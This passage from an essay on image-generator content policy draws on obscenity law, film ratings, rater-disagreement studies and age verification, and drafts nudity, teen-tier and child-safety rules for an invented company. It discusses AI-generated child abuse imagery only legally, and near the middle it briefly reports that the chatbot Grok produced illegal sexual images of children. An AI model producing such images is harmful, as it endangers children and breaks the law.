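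Two federal appeals courts then drew opposite conclusions from these opinions. In *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), two men had sent unsolicited emails advertising pornographic websites. They argued that nobody can control where an email ends up, so local standards would subject it to "the least tolerant community in the country" (quoted in EFF's *Speech*). The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, agreed that juries must apply a national standard to obscenity online. It was the first federal appeals court to call for one, according to Kagan's *Obscenity on the Internet* (2010). The court still upheld the men's convictions, according to FindLaw's *US v. Kilbride* (2009), because the trial judge's failure to explain a national standard was not plain error.

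About three months later, in *USA v. Paul F. Little* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit declined to follow *Kilbride* and applied local standards to uphold the conviction of a Los Angeles pornographer whom prosecutors had tried in Florida. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, pointed out that this approach lets the government download material in the most restrictive community it can find and prosecute the distributor there. The court marked its opinion "do not publish", so it doesn't bind later courts.

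*Little* allows the heckler's veto that Breyer feared. *Kilbride* avoids it but makes the jurors' job harder, because they may know what their neighbours tolerate but can only guess about people far away.

Companies that run image generators have an advantage over the websites of 2002 because they can usually tell which country a user is in. This makes Thomas's advice to target particular communities fairly practical for them. They can also find out what people in those communities think, which neither court asked the jurors to do.

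### How the British film board asks the public

The American film industry leaves its ratings to a board of parents, but the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) surveys the public every four or five years and revises its guidelines. For the guidelines that took effect on 1 May 2024, it consulted 12,000 people across the UK in 2023. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes an online survey, focus groups, film screenings and parties where teenagers watched material together. Between them, participants saw 33 feature films, 28 trailers and 151 clips. The researchers tested scenes of sexual violence in a separate online group so people could discuss them more openly.

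People objected to the nudity, sexual detail and length of some sex scenes that the board had rated 12A, which lets younger children in with an adult. Similar scenes are now more likely to get a 15. But the board became more lenient about brief, unglamorous cannabis use at 12A and about some sexual jokes on the border between 15 and 18. A board that relied on its own instincts might have wrongly assumed that public opinion was loosening or tightening on everything.

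The BBFC also judges foreign films by British public opinion rather than the artist's own taste. Its *Policy and Classification Research* lists a 2025 study of what the public thinks about sexualised content in anime (Japanese animation).

This is good evidence of British opinion, but it is less helpful when the British disagree with one another, because a rating has to favour one view. The public was also judging whole films and clips, and mostly deciding how old a viewer should be. An image company would have to ask a different question about single pictures that someone had requested.

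### How much people disagree about the same picture

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a dataset called DIVE by asking 637 people to rate 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt. They recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Each image received ratings from people in at least 20 of the groups.

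Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers had deliberately favoured images that divided trained safety raters, so people would probably agree more about ordinary requests.

Belonging to a different group explained surprisingly little of this. The probability that a random woman's score was higher than a random man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters the figure was 0.57, and for the youngest and oldest generations it was 0.503. Women agreed with one another only about 4 per cent more than they agreed with men. Some narrower groups, particularly young Black raters, agreed more among themselves, but a company can still infer very little about what offends a user from that user's gender or age.

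Compared with the diverse raters, the trained raters missed more images involving bias, such as stereotypes, than sexually explicit ones. A company may therefore need outside opinion more for its rules on stereotypes than for its rule on nudity, at least in Britain and the United States, where all of DIVE's raters lived.

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) re-examined DIVE and seven other datasets. They assigned raters to four cultural groups, using their countries and a map of national values drawn from the World Values Survey. Of 887 DIVE images with enough ratings, 123 (13.9 per cent) came out as unsafe for exactly one of the four groups. A company would pass any of these images if its panel left out the one group that found it unsafe.

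The criteria for this result were lenient. As few as three raters could represent a group, any score above "not at all harmful" counted as unsafe, and the result had only to be more likely than not. With a stricter threshold, the rate across the datasets fell to about 3 per cent. Adding culture to age, gender and ethnicity improved predictions in six of the eight datasets, but not in DIVE.

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, found a much larger gap. Five American and five Chinese annotators answered questions about 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. One example was convenience-store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and Chinese people with fresh, reliable meals. Agreement was high within each group (0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese), but the two groups' average scores had a correlation of −0.12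 and differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had looked for questions that would split the groups, and none of the questions were about nudity, so the size of the gap can't be applied to judgments of nudity. The study does show that a panel's members can agree closely with one another and still be a poor guide to how people in another country would judge the same images.

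Using a model in place of the foreign panel would be cheaper. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 prompts for everyday scenes that carry an insulting or otherwise harmful meaning in one region. A model with no cultural instructions scored their harm 0.82 points lower, on a ten-point scale, than the same model playing an expert from that region. Cultural context clearly changes a model's ratings, but the study compared them with those of a simulated expert, not a real one. Saakyan and colleagues tested models against people's ratings of text and found that the models could not reliably stand in for people from different cultures, though they could help select items for people to check.

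### Four options for a global product

A company could forbid whatever any sizeable market finds offensive. This appeals for the same reasons it appealed to the studios, because there is only one rule to maintain and regulators are unlikely to complain that it is too loose. But it gives each of these markets Breyer's heckler's veto, and the bans add up. Jang and colleagues' scenes include gestures that are innocent in most of the world, and a company that applied this rule literally would have to ban them everywhere.

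A single strict rule often reflects the worries of the people who wrote it. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tried 161 prompts on five generators. All but Midjourney refused the prompt for "a breastfeeding baby". The researchers accuse American companies of "cultural colonization" and trace this partly to Puritan ideas about modesty. Four of the five generators refused to draw a pole dancer, but all five would draw a mafia boss, which supports the researchers' view.

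Their explanation is weaker than their evidence, partly because Stability AI, which made three of the five models, has its headquarters in London. Any prompt containing the word "nude" also failed, even one for visitors looking at a sculpture in a museum, which looks more like the result of a crude word filter than a moral code. But a Danish midwife gets the same refusal whatever the cause, and nobody in Denmark had a say in it.

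The company could answer that complaint with regional rules, surveying each market as the British board does and applying the local result. Some generators may already treat regions differently without intending to, since *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that refusals in some systems varied with the regional setting of the prompt. But deliberate regional rules let local majorities decide what local minorities may see. If the studios had followed regional taste in 1935, interracial couples in Mississippi would still have found no films about people like themselves. A company today would face similar demands about pictures of gay weddings, and once it has built regional controls, governments will ask to use them.

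A global majority vote treats every user equally, but it can impose one country's taste on another. Suppose a generator has 60 million adult users in one country, where 75 per cent object to a bare nipple in a breastfeeding scene, and 40 million in a second, where 20 per cent object. That makes 45 million objectors in the first country and 8 million in the second, or 53 per cent of all users. The generator would therefore cover the nipple in both countries, although 80 per cent of users in the second do not object to it. *Pope* gives another reason for caution, because a picture can be valuable even if most people see no use for it.

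Users could instead choose their own standards. Google lets people turn off SafeSearch, its filter for explicit search results, and Riccio and colleagues contrast this with generators that simply refuse requests. A user setting fits the DIVE results because the company doesn't have to guess a person's taste from their age or country. It fails when the offended person isn't the user. Someone who enjoys racist caricatures can't consent on behalf of the people in them, and a picture made under one person's setting can end up in a group chat with people who chose a different one. The company still has to pick a default, which many users will never change.

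### The breastfeeding request

The four options give different answers to the café request, and to a midwife's request for a diagram of how a baby should latch on:

| Option | Café scene | Midwife's diagram | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest common rule | Refuse | Refuse | Users everywhere else |
| Regional rules | Varies by country | Varies by country | People who disagree with their neighbours |
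| Majority opinion, as in the example | Cover the nipple | Depends on a separate vote | The more permissive country |
| User-chosen settings | Cover the nipple unless the user changes the setting | Depends on the setting | People who receive the picture later |

The invented company uses settings for the café scene, but not for the diagram or for pictures of real people. It adds these clauses:

- *The rule against editing a picture of a real person so that the person appears to be wearing less is the same in every country, and no setting changes it.*
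- *The subjects that call for nudity, including how to breastfeed, are the same in every country.*
- *In everyday scenes, the generator covers nipples, buttocks and genitals unless an adult user has switched on non-sexual nudity.*
- *Public galleries show only pictures that meet the default setting.*
- *If a country's law forbids more, the generator follows that law only there, and tells the user why it has refused.*

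The first clause protects people from injury, so local opinion about offence is irrelevant to it. The second borrows from *Pope* the principle that a work's value doesn't depend on local approval. A breastfeeding diagram is equally useful in Utah and Copenhagen, even if people in one of them find it offensive.

Under the third clause, the Danish user still has to change a setting to see something she might see on a park bench. The company accepts this because wrongly hiding nudity is less harmful than wrongly showing it. She can change the setting in a few seconds, but a user who didn't expect nudity has already seen it.

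That argument doesn't show that many people would mind, so the company tests the default. It shows the covered and uncovered café scenes to several hundred adults in each of its largest markets, and asks whether the picture could hurt anyone and whether they would mind seeing it without having asked for nudity. It takes the idea of asking two separate questions from *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), in which raters in India and Singapore judged separately whether an AI model's reply was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate. If only a small minority in every market would mind, the company will uncover the nipple by default and let those who object switch the covering back on.

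## Using age tiers instead of one line for everyone

The setting for non-sexual nudity is open only to adults, so the invented company has to decide what younger users may see and how it will identify them. It needs an age tier, which is a set of rules that applies only to users or viewers in a given age range.

Hollywood had no age tiers for almost forty years, although the 1930 Production Code discussed them. It accepted that some stories might harm the young without harming adults, and suggested that special theatres for adults could show such films. Some ordinary cinemas already declared certain films "adults only", but the Code described this as unsatisfactory and only partly effective. Cinema owners had little reason to turn away a fifteen-year-old who could pay. The studios therefore kept one set of rules for everyone, which in practice took children into account.

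### Two decisions on the same day

In October 1965 a 16-year-old boy twice bought a pair of "girlie" magazines at Sam's Stationery and Luncheonette in Bellmore, Long Island. The owner, Sam Ginsberg, could legally have sold them to anyone aged 17 or over, but a New York law passed that year made it a crime to sell younger people pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors".

The law defined nudity by listing body parts, including any part of a woman's breast below the top of the nipple. It combined this list with the existing three-part test for obscenity, applied to minors instead of adults. A picture was harmful if it appealed mainly to minors' shameful or morbid interest in sex, offended adult opinion about what suits minors, and had no redeeming social importance for minors.

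In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a store owner who sold a 16-year-old magazines that were legal to sell to adults. Lawyers call the idea "variable obscenity", because whether a magazine is obscene can depend on who is buying it. The Court reasoned that parents have a basic claim to direct how their children grow up, which the law may support, and that the state has its own interest in children's welfare.

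The Court didn't require proof that such magazines harm anyone, as long as legislators could rationally think so. That is a much weaker standard than the Williams Committee set for adults, and perhaps too weak. The parents' interest depends less on such proof. A mother may reasonably want to decide when her son sees these pictures even if they wouldn't harm him, and under the New York law she could still buy him the magazine herself.

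The law also excused honest mistakes about a customer's age. A court had to acquit a seller who proved he had made a reasonable attempt to find it out. A later version specified what counted as a reasonable attempt, such as looking at a driving licence or a draft card.

On the same day, 22 April 1968, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a second case about young audiences, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas*, but this time it struck down the law as too vague. The vote was eight to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas (1968)*. The Dallas ordinance had a board classify films as suitable or "not suitable for young persons", meaning people under 16. The board had to restrict a film if, in its judgement, the film portrayed brutality or depravity in a way likely to incite the young to crime or delinquency, and a similar clause covered sex.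 It restricted Louis Malle's comedy *Viva Maria*. The justices thought the ordinance's wording gave the censor a "roving commission". They rejected the arguments that vagueness matters less when a board only classifies films or when it means to protect children.

New York passed two laws on sales to minors in 1965, a week apart. Ginsberg broke the one that listed body parts. The other forbade magazines that would appeal to the "curiosity as to sex" of people under 18, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down for being vague in *Rabeck v. New York* (1968). A company's teen tier that excludes "mature" or "age-inappropriate" pictures would be just as vague.

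### The American film ratings

The studios could now expect cities to write clearer versions of the Dallas ordinance, each with its own age limit. In November 1968 their trade association, today the Motion Picture Association (MPA), replaced the failing Production Code with four ratings: G, M, R and X. In a university thesis on the system, Respress says the ratings were meant to guide adults on which films suited children. G films were for everyone and M films for "mature" audiences. Under-16s needed a parent or guardian to see an R film and could not see an X film. The association later changed M to PG and raised the age limit to 17.

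The Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) describes how the ratings board works today. Its members are parents, who must have a child aged five to 15 when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, or until their youngest child turns 21. They watch all of each film, give it the rating they think most American parents would choose, and briefly describe the reasons, such as violence or strong language. Film-makers can appeal against a rating. The system is voluntary, though many cinemas won't show a film without a rating.

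PG-13 dates from July 1984. Parents had complained that summer about two PG films, *Gremlins* and *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*. In the second, a priest pulls a beating heart out of a man's chest. The new rating warned that some material might not suit children under 13, but it was only advice, so a ten-year-old could still buy a ticket alone.

The highest tier, X, had a different problem. It did not at first mean pornography, and *Midnight Cowboy* won the Oscar for best picture with an X rating. But the association had not registered X as a trademark, so anyone could put it on a film, and pornographers labelled their films X or XXX. Many newspapers then refused to advertise X-rated films, even serious ones, and many cinemas refused to book them. In 1990 the association replaced X with NC-17, which it registered as a trademark. The first film to receive the new rating was *Henry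 & June*, a drama about the writers Henry Miller and Anaïs Nin.

The new name didn't help much, because some cinemas, newspapers and video shops treated NC-17 films as they had treated X films. Studios often made directors promise to deliver an R-rated film. For the American release of *Eyes Wide Shut* in 1999, Warner Bros. added computer-generated figures to an orgy scene to hide parts of it and avoid an NC-17. Adults were legally free to see the original version, but American cinemas didn't show it. An adult tier gives adults more choice only if somebody is willing to sell the works in it.

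### Drift within the tiers

What an age tier allows can also change gradually while its name stays the same. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues, 2013) examined half of the thirty top-selling films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 in total. Trained coders recorded whether each five-minute segment contained violence. Starting with films from 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, they also recorded whether the violent segments contained guns.

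By 2012, the rate of violence in films had more than doubled since 1950, and gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985. PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films when the rating was new, but by 2012 they had more than R films. *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and Jamieson, 2017) extended the count to 2015 and found that PG-13 films still had more gun violence than R films.

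These counts show that the contents of the tier changed, but not why. The board may have become more tolerant. Studios may also have learned to make action films that stay just inside an unchanged limit, since a PG-13 film can sell tickets to teenagers. Coders who count guns would record a bloodless shoot-out and a gory one the same way, although the board treats them differently. At PG-13, the board generally doesn't allow violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent, so much superhero violence can qualify.

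There is some evidence that parents' standards can slip quickly. Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2014), in *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, showed 1,000 American parents six short movie scenes and asked for the youngest age at which a child should see each film. After the first scenes, the average answer was 16.9 years for violence and 17.2 for sex. By the last, it was 13.9 and 14.0. Because the scenes were shown in random order, the drop apparently came from parents getting used to them. Members of the ratings board watch films for years, so their standards may slip too.

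In a 2018 study by Romer and colleagues, 610 parents judged gun violence in PG-13 films suitable from about age 15 if the shooting seemed justified, and from about 16 if it didn't. This suggests the board's rating is looser than the parental opinion it is supposed to follow, at least for guns.

The people who label training pictures can become desensitised in this way, though the software itself doesn't. A company with a teen tier could keep a few hundred old pictures, mix them into each year's labelling work without telling the labellers, and check whether the grades have changed. The ratings board could do something similar with films from 1985.

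### Meta and the PG-13 label

On 14 October 2025 Meta announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would use settings "guided by" the PG-13 rating. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*, the settings stopped teenagers from following age-inappropriate accounts or searching for terms such as "eating disorders", and were meant to prevent improper answers from Meta's AI. Meta told parents that teenagers might occasionally see suggestive content or hear strong language, as they might in a PG-13 film.

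Meta had not asked the MPA, whose chairman, Charles Rivkin, objected the same day. On 28 October the association sent a cease-and-desist letter telling Meta to dissociate its teen accounts and AI tools from the ratings "immediately and permanently". The MPA's lawyer argued that Meta's claim was false because parents watch whole films to decide a rating, while Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*). The association also warned that Meta's use of the PG-13 name could erode the trust it had built over decades.

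Meta replied that it had never claimed the ratings board would assess Instagram posts, and that it only wanted to describe its settings in terms parents knew. It also called its wording "nominative fair use", which lets a company use another's trademark to refer to the trademark owner's product. In December it changed "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added a disclaimer.

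Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) announced a settlement on 31 March 2026, effective 15 April. Meta agreed to use the term "PG-13" much less when describing teen accounts, and to include a disclaimer that begins "There are lots of differences between social media and movies." The rest of the disclaimer explains that the MPA does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram, and that Meta's moderation systems are not a ratings board. The MPA quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the teen policies would not change. The dispute was therefore about how Meta described its policies, and neither side published a test of whether Instagram's teen feed resembled a PG-13 film.

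Meta had a reasonable point, because many American parents know roughly how much skin and swearing to expect from PG-13, and few will read a content policy. But the rating also depends on a film's length and context. A PG-13 film can use the harshest sexual swear word once, but a second use normally makes it an R. More than brief nudity requires at least a PG-13, and such nudity generally can't be sexual in a PG-13 film. "Once" and "brief" are clear limits in a two-hour film, but not in a feed that never ends or a still picture, which has no length. A teenager could ask a generator for forty pictures, each no stronger than one shot in a PG-13 film, and end up with a collection unlike any film with that rating.

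A company that borrows the PG-13 label also has to decide which year's standard to use. A teen tier based on the films of 1985 would allow far less gun violence than one based on the films of 2015. Users outside the United States may not know the label, which reflects the opinions of American parents.

Parents on the MPA's board approved the films in which gun violence tripled, which makes its emphasis on human judgement less convincing. The MPA also had commercial reasons to object, and given the history of the X rating, it probably had good reason to protect the PG-13 name. The invented company avoids the dispute by copying the board's short descriptions instead of its rating names. Parents can learn more about a picture from "No nudity except in art and diagrams" than from "PG-13", though the description is less catchy.

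### Finding out how old a user is

A website can't judge a customer's age by sight, as a shop assistant can. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the sites' material is sexual and harmful to minors. The sites must use identity documents or records of transactions such as a mortgage. Justice Thomas, for the majority, held that adults have no constitutional right to avoid an age check, and that the burden on them was incidental to keeping children out. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have required Texas to show that no less burdensome method would work as well. She worried about adults having to reveal their identity and viewing habits to a website's operator.

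The Texas law wouldn't apply to a general-purpose generator, because far fewer than a third of its pictures are sexual. It could well apply to a site that specialised in explicit generated images, and after *Paxton* states have more freedom to write broader laws.

Companies outside such laws can estimate ages instead. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a tier for users aged 13 to 17 with stronger limits on explicit sexual and graphic content. The system places users in the tier if they give an age in that range or software estimates they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as the topics people discuss, the times of day they use the service and the age of the account. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also manage some features, including image generation, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens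 Adds New Safeguards*.

The estimates can be badly wrong. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, tested ChatGPT accounts that it had registered with an age of 19. *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that the accounts never moved to the teen tier over many days, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The group did not test ChatGPT's image generation, but it did test images and video from xAI's chatbot Grok, using accounts for teenage users. It found unacceptable risks in every mode it tried, including one called Kids Mode.

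Wrong age estimates were one reason OpenAI dropped its plan for an adult tier. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. When people attacked the decision, he defended it by comparing it to society's separate treatment of R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

OpenAI's planned adult mode would have allowed erotic text, but Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* explains that explicit images, audio and video would have stayed off limits. The company's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the mode, partly because they thought erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At one point, the age-checking software was also classifying about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Decoder's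 *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

OpenAI delayed the launch twice and shelved the plan indefinitely in late March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that investors had become nervous after Grok produced illegal sexual images of children. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats before deciding. In September the project still had no launch date and the existing restrictions remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). As with NC-17, commercial worries helped keep material from adults who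 could legally have had it.

Misclassifying an adult as a minor is less dangerous than the reverse, but it can happen to more people. Suppose a generator has 100 million adult users and 10 million under 18, and its software misclassifies 12 per cent of the minors and 5 per cent of the adults. That puts 1.2 million minors in the adult tier and 5 million adults in the teen tier, where adults make up 36 per cent of the users. The company could keep more minors out of the adult tier by making the software require stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then misplace even more adults.

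Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can usually correct the error only by giving up some privacy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were annoyed by this. OpenAI sends them to an outside firm, Persona, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. The arrangement is fairly careful, but users have to trust both companies to follow it. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor. Discord had collected the photographs to handle age appeals, so some of those affected were probably adults it had mistaken for children.

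How much age checking is worthwhile depends on how much the tiers differ. If the adult tier contains pornography, a child who slips through will see it, so requiring identity documents may be justified. If the adult tier adds only an uncovered breast in a café scene, collecting millions of passports would create a bigger danger than it removes.

### A teen tier for the nudity rule

The invented company bans graphic images for everyone, so its tiers can be close together. It first has to add a reason to its purpose line, because protecting real people and sparing users unwanted nudity don't explain why a 15-year-old shouldn't get a picture he has asked for. It borrows one from *Ginsberg*:

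*Purpose, added: to avoid giving children sexual images that their parents have not agreed to.*

The company can defend this without claiming to know that a picture of a woman in lingerie damages a teenager. It then writes the tier:

- *Users under 18, and users who have not given an age, are in the teen tier. So are users whose stated age the software doubts, until they confirm it.*
- *In the teen tier, the generator does not show a person wearing only underwear or lingerie, and the setting for non-sexual nudity is unavailable.*
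- *The subjects that call for nudity are the same in both tiers. In the teen tier the generator shows them only as diagrams, drawings, paintings or sculpture.*
- *A parent with a linked account can make the teen tier stricter but not looser.*
- *The rule against editing a picture of a real person so that the person appears to be wearing less is the same in both tiers.*

Staff wanted the second clause to ban "seductive" pictures, but they named the clothing instead because of the Dallas ordinance. The clause will sometimes be a nuisance. For example, a pupil writing about Victorian dress can't have a picture of a woman in a corset and drawers, though she can have one of the same clothes on a tailor's dummy.

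The third clause keeps anatomy and breast self-examination available to teenagers, who need biology diagrams at least as much as adults do. The fourth is stricter than New York's law, which allowed a parent to buy the magazine, because the company can't easily tell whether a linked "parent" is a parent or an older friend.

| Request | Adult tier | Teen tier |
|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors beside a nude statue | Allow | Allow |
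| A mother breastfeeding in a café | Cover the nipple unless the user has changed the setting | Cover the nipple |
| A breast self-examination diagram | Allow | Allow |
| A life-drawing study | Allow | Allow |
| A seductive portrait of an invented adult in lingerie | Allow | Refuse |
| A colleague's photograph, edited to show her in underwear | Refuse | Refuse |

Only the lingerie portrait gets a different answer by default, so a wrong guess about someone's age does limited damage either way. The company therefore accepts a stated age unless its software finds strong evidence against it. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager can confirm her age with a selfie, which an outside firm checks and deletes, or stay in the teen tier and lose very little.

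The age limit will still look arbitrary to people close to it. A 17-year-old preparing an art-school portfolio can get a drawing of a nude adult model but not a photographic reference, while her classmate who turned 18 last week can get both.

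## Setting fixed prohibitions for images of children and real people

The teen tier limits what young users may see, but the invented company still has no rule about showing children. Its graded scale and its list of subjects that call for nudity cover only adult bodies. Its rule about real people forbids editing someone's picture so that they appear to be wearing less. So far it has refused every exception, even for a woman who had a good reason and wanted to edit her own photograph.

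Images of children and images of real people both need rules with few or no exceptions, for much the same reason. The person the picture could harm is not part of the conversation, so the user can claim anything about her age or consent. Any exception would depend on the user's word, and the user may be lying. Wrongly blocking a picture usually does much less harm than wrongly allowing one, because the user can ask for a slightly different picture.

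### Injury to the child in the picture

Paul Ferber, a Manhattan bookshop owner, sold an undercover police officer two films of young boys in sexual acts. A jury acquitted him of promoting obscene material but convicted him under a separate New York law, which banned the sale of material showing sexual performances by children under 16, whether or not the material was obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that law without dissent.

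The Court relied on the injury to the child. It called distribution "intrinsically related to the sexual abuse of children", because a film is a lasting record that continues to harm the child as it circulates, and because sales give people a reason to make more. It considered the *Miller* test irrelevant, since a film can have serious value and still record the abuse of a child. The Court suggested that if a serious work needed such a scene, the director could use an adult who looked younger.

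In 1996 Congress banned much of what that suggestion had allowed. The new law covered sexual pictures that merely "appear to be" of a minor, including computer-made images and films with youthful adult actors. The Court struck the ban down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because it prohibited speech that "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court also worried that the ban might cover film versions of *Romeo and Juliet*. The government had argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, and that convincing fakes would make it hard to prosecute people who had real images. The Court answered that a state can't suppress lawful speech because someone might misuse it, or because it resembles unlawful speech.

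The 1996 law also banned altering an innocent picture of a real child to make it look sexual. Nobody in the case challenged that clause, so the Court did not rule on it, but remarked that such pictures involve the interests of real children and are in that way closer to the films in *Ferber*. American law has therefore long treated a picture made from an uploaded photo of a real child differently from a picture of an invented child.

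### The 2003 law and *United States v. Anderegg*

Congress tried again in 2003 and based its new offence on obscenity. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess obscene depictions of minors engaged in sexually explicit conduct. It covers drawings, cartoons and sculptures as well as photographs, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the minor exists.

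Prosecutors have used the law against people who receive such pictures. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton over anime images, which he argued the Constitution protected because they showed no real children. The appeal judges disagreed because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images of children, real or fictional, according to the opinion reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*.

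In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the state can't punish someone for keeping obscene material in his own home. But in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to ban home possession of sexual images of real children because of the injury to those children. Neither case covered someone who makes realistic sexual images of invented children on his own computer.

Police arrested Steven Anderegg in Wisconsin in 2024 for allegedly using Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to generate images of child sexual abuse. According to a court filing described in The Independent, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them showing such abuse. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a child under 16. In 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge, and the government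 appealed.

The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, affirmed the dismissal on 25 August 2026. According to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges applied *Stanley* and *Ashcroft* and found that those cases had already rejected every justification the government offered. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, accepted that AI images of invented children are now almost impossible to tell from photographs of real ones. He had concerns about the lines the precedents draw, but wrote that "we are not free to redraw them ourselves" (quoted in The Federalist, 2026). The panel was unanimous, and one judge wrote a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for more guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026).

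PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* notes that the ruling applies only to home possession of images that don't depict a particular child. The appeal concerned only the possession charge, so the ruling doesn't clear Anderegg of making the images, distributing them or sending them to a minor.

### The case for a company rule stricter than the law

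*Anderegg* concerned a man in his own home, so a company that makes pictures for strangers can't rely on it. *Ashcroft* limits what governments may punish, not what a company may prohibit. A company may therefore ban every sexual image of a child, real or invented, and has good reasons to do so.

The first is that the company can't be sure an invented child is entirely invented. A user may have uploaded a photograph of a niece or described her closely. Some of the training pictures may also have been illegal. In 2023 researchers at Stanford confirmed about a thousand child abuse images among the pictures linked in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Ashcroft*, the Court assumed that no real child was used to make a virtual image, which is less certain when a model has learned from photographs.

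Convincing fakes can also hurt children who don't appear in them. Police who find a new picture have to work out whether there is a child to rescue, and each fake takes time away from that work. The Court dismissed a similar argument in 2002, when it doubted that abusers would risk prosecution for using real children if computer images worked just as well. Judge Lee's remark about indistinguishable images suggests that the argument deserves more weight now, at least from a company that only has to decide what to make. The charge that Anderegg sent such images to a child resembles the misuse that the government described in *Ashcroft*.

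The stricter rule prohibits some lawful art. An illustrator working on a novel about abuse, or a director planning *Romeo and Juliet*, may want a scene that this company will not produce. The company can still offer them images of a frightened child on a staircase or two clothed teenagers on a balcony, and they can hire an artist for other lawful scenes.

### The age of someone who doesn't exist

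Under the New York law in *Ferber*, a court could establish how old a boy was on the day of filming. An invented figure has no date of birth, so the company has to decide whether to go by the age the user typed or the age the figure appears to be.

The company goes by the typed age or the apparent age, whichever is younger. Otherwise a user could get around the rule by adding "aged 21" to a request for a figure who looks 13, or get a sexual picture of a character described as a schoolgirl of 15 as long as she looked older. Britain's law on indecent images goes by appearance. It treats a computer-made picture that looks like a photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some physical features are an adult's.

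People and software both guess ages badly near 18. Suppose a classifier's estimates of apparent age have a standard deviation of three years. If the company set the threshold at 18, a figure who looks 17 to most viewers would pass 37 per cent of the time. With the threshold at 25, the same figure would pass about 0.4 per cent of the time. British supermarkets use the same margin when they ask alcohol buyers who look under 25 to prove their age.

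The margin causes many wrong refusals. With the threshold at 25, the classifier would reject 84 per cent of figures who look 22, and about 5 per cent of figures who look 30. These refusals are less serious than they would be for real people, because the figures are drawings and the generator can redo the picture with an older-looking woman. The company applies the margin only to invented people who are naked or in underwear, so it doesn't affect pictures such as ordinary birthday cards.

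### Sally Mann's photographs in Fort Worth

Art photography of children has long been part of the dispute over banning nudity. The American photographer Sally Mann photographed her son and two daughters over several years at the family's summer home in Virginia, sometimes naked, and published the pictures as *Immediate Family* in 1992. Since then, museums have shown the series and some critics have objected to it.

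In January 2025, after complaints from local politicians and activists, police in Fort Worth, Texas, seized several of the photographs from an exhibition at the city's Modern Art Museum and investigated whether they were child pornography. In March a grand jury declined to bring charges, and the police agreed to return the photographs. Nudity alone has never been enough for that crime. American law requires sexual conduct, which includes a lewd display of the genitals, and *Ferber* itself treated nudity without such conduct as protected.

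The grand jury's decision seems right to me only in the sense that the law required it.

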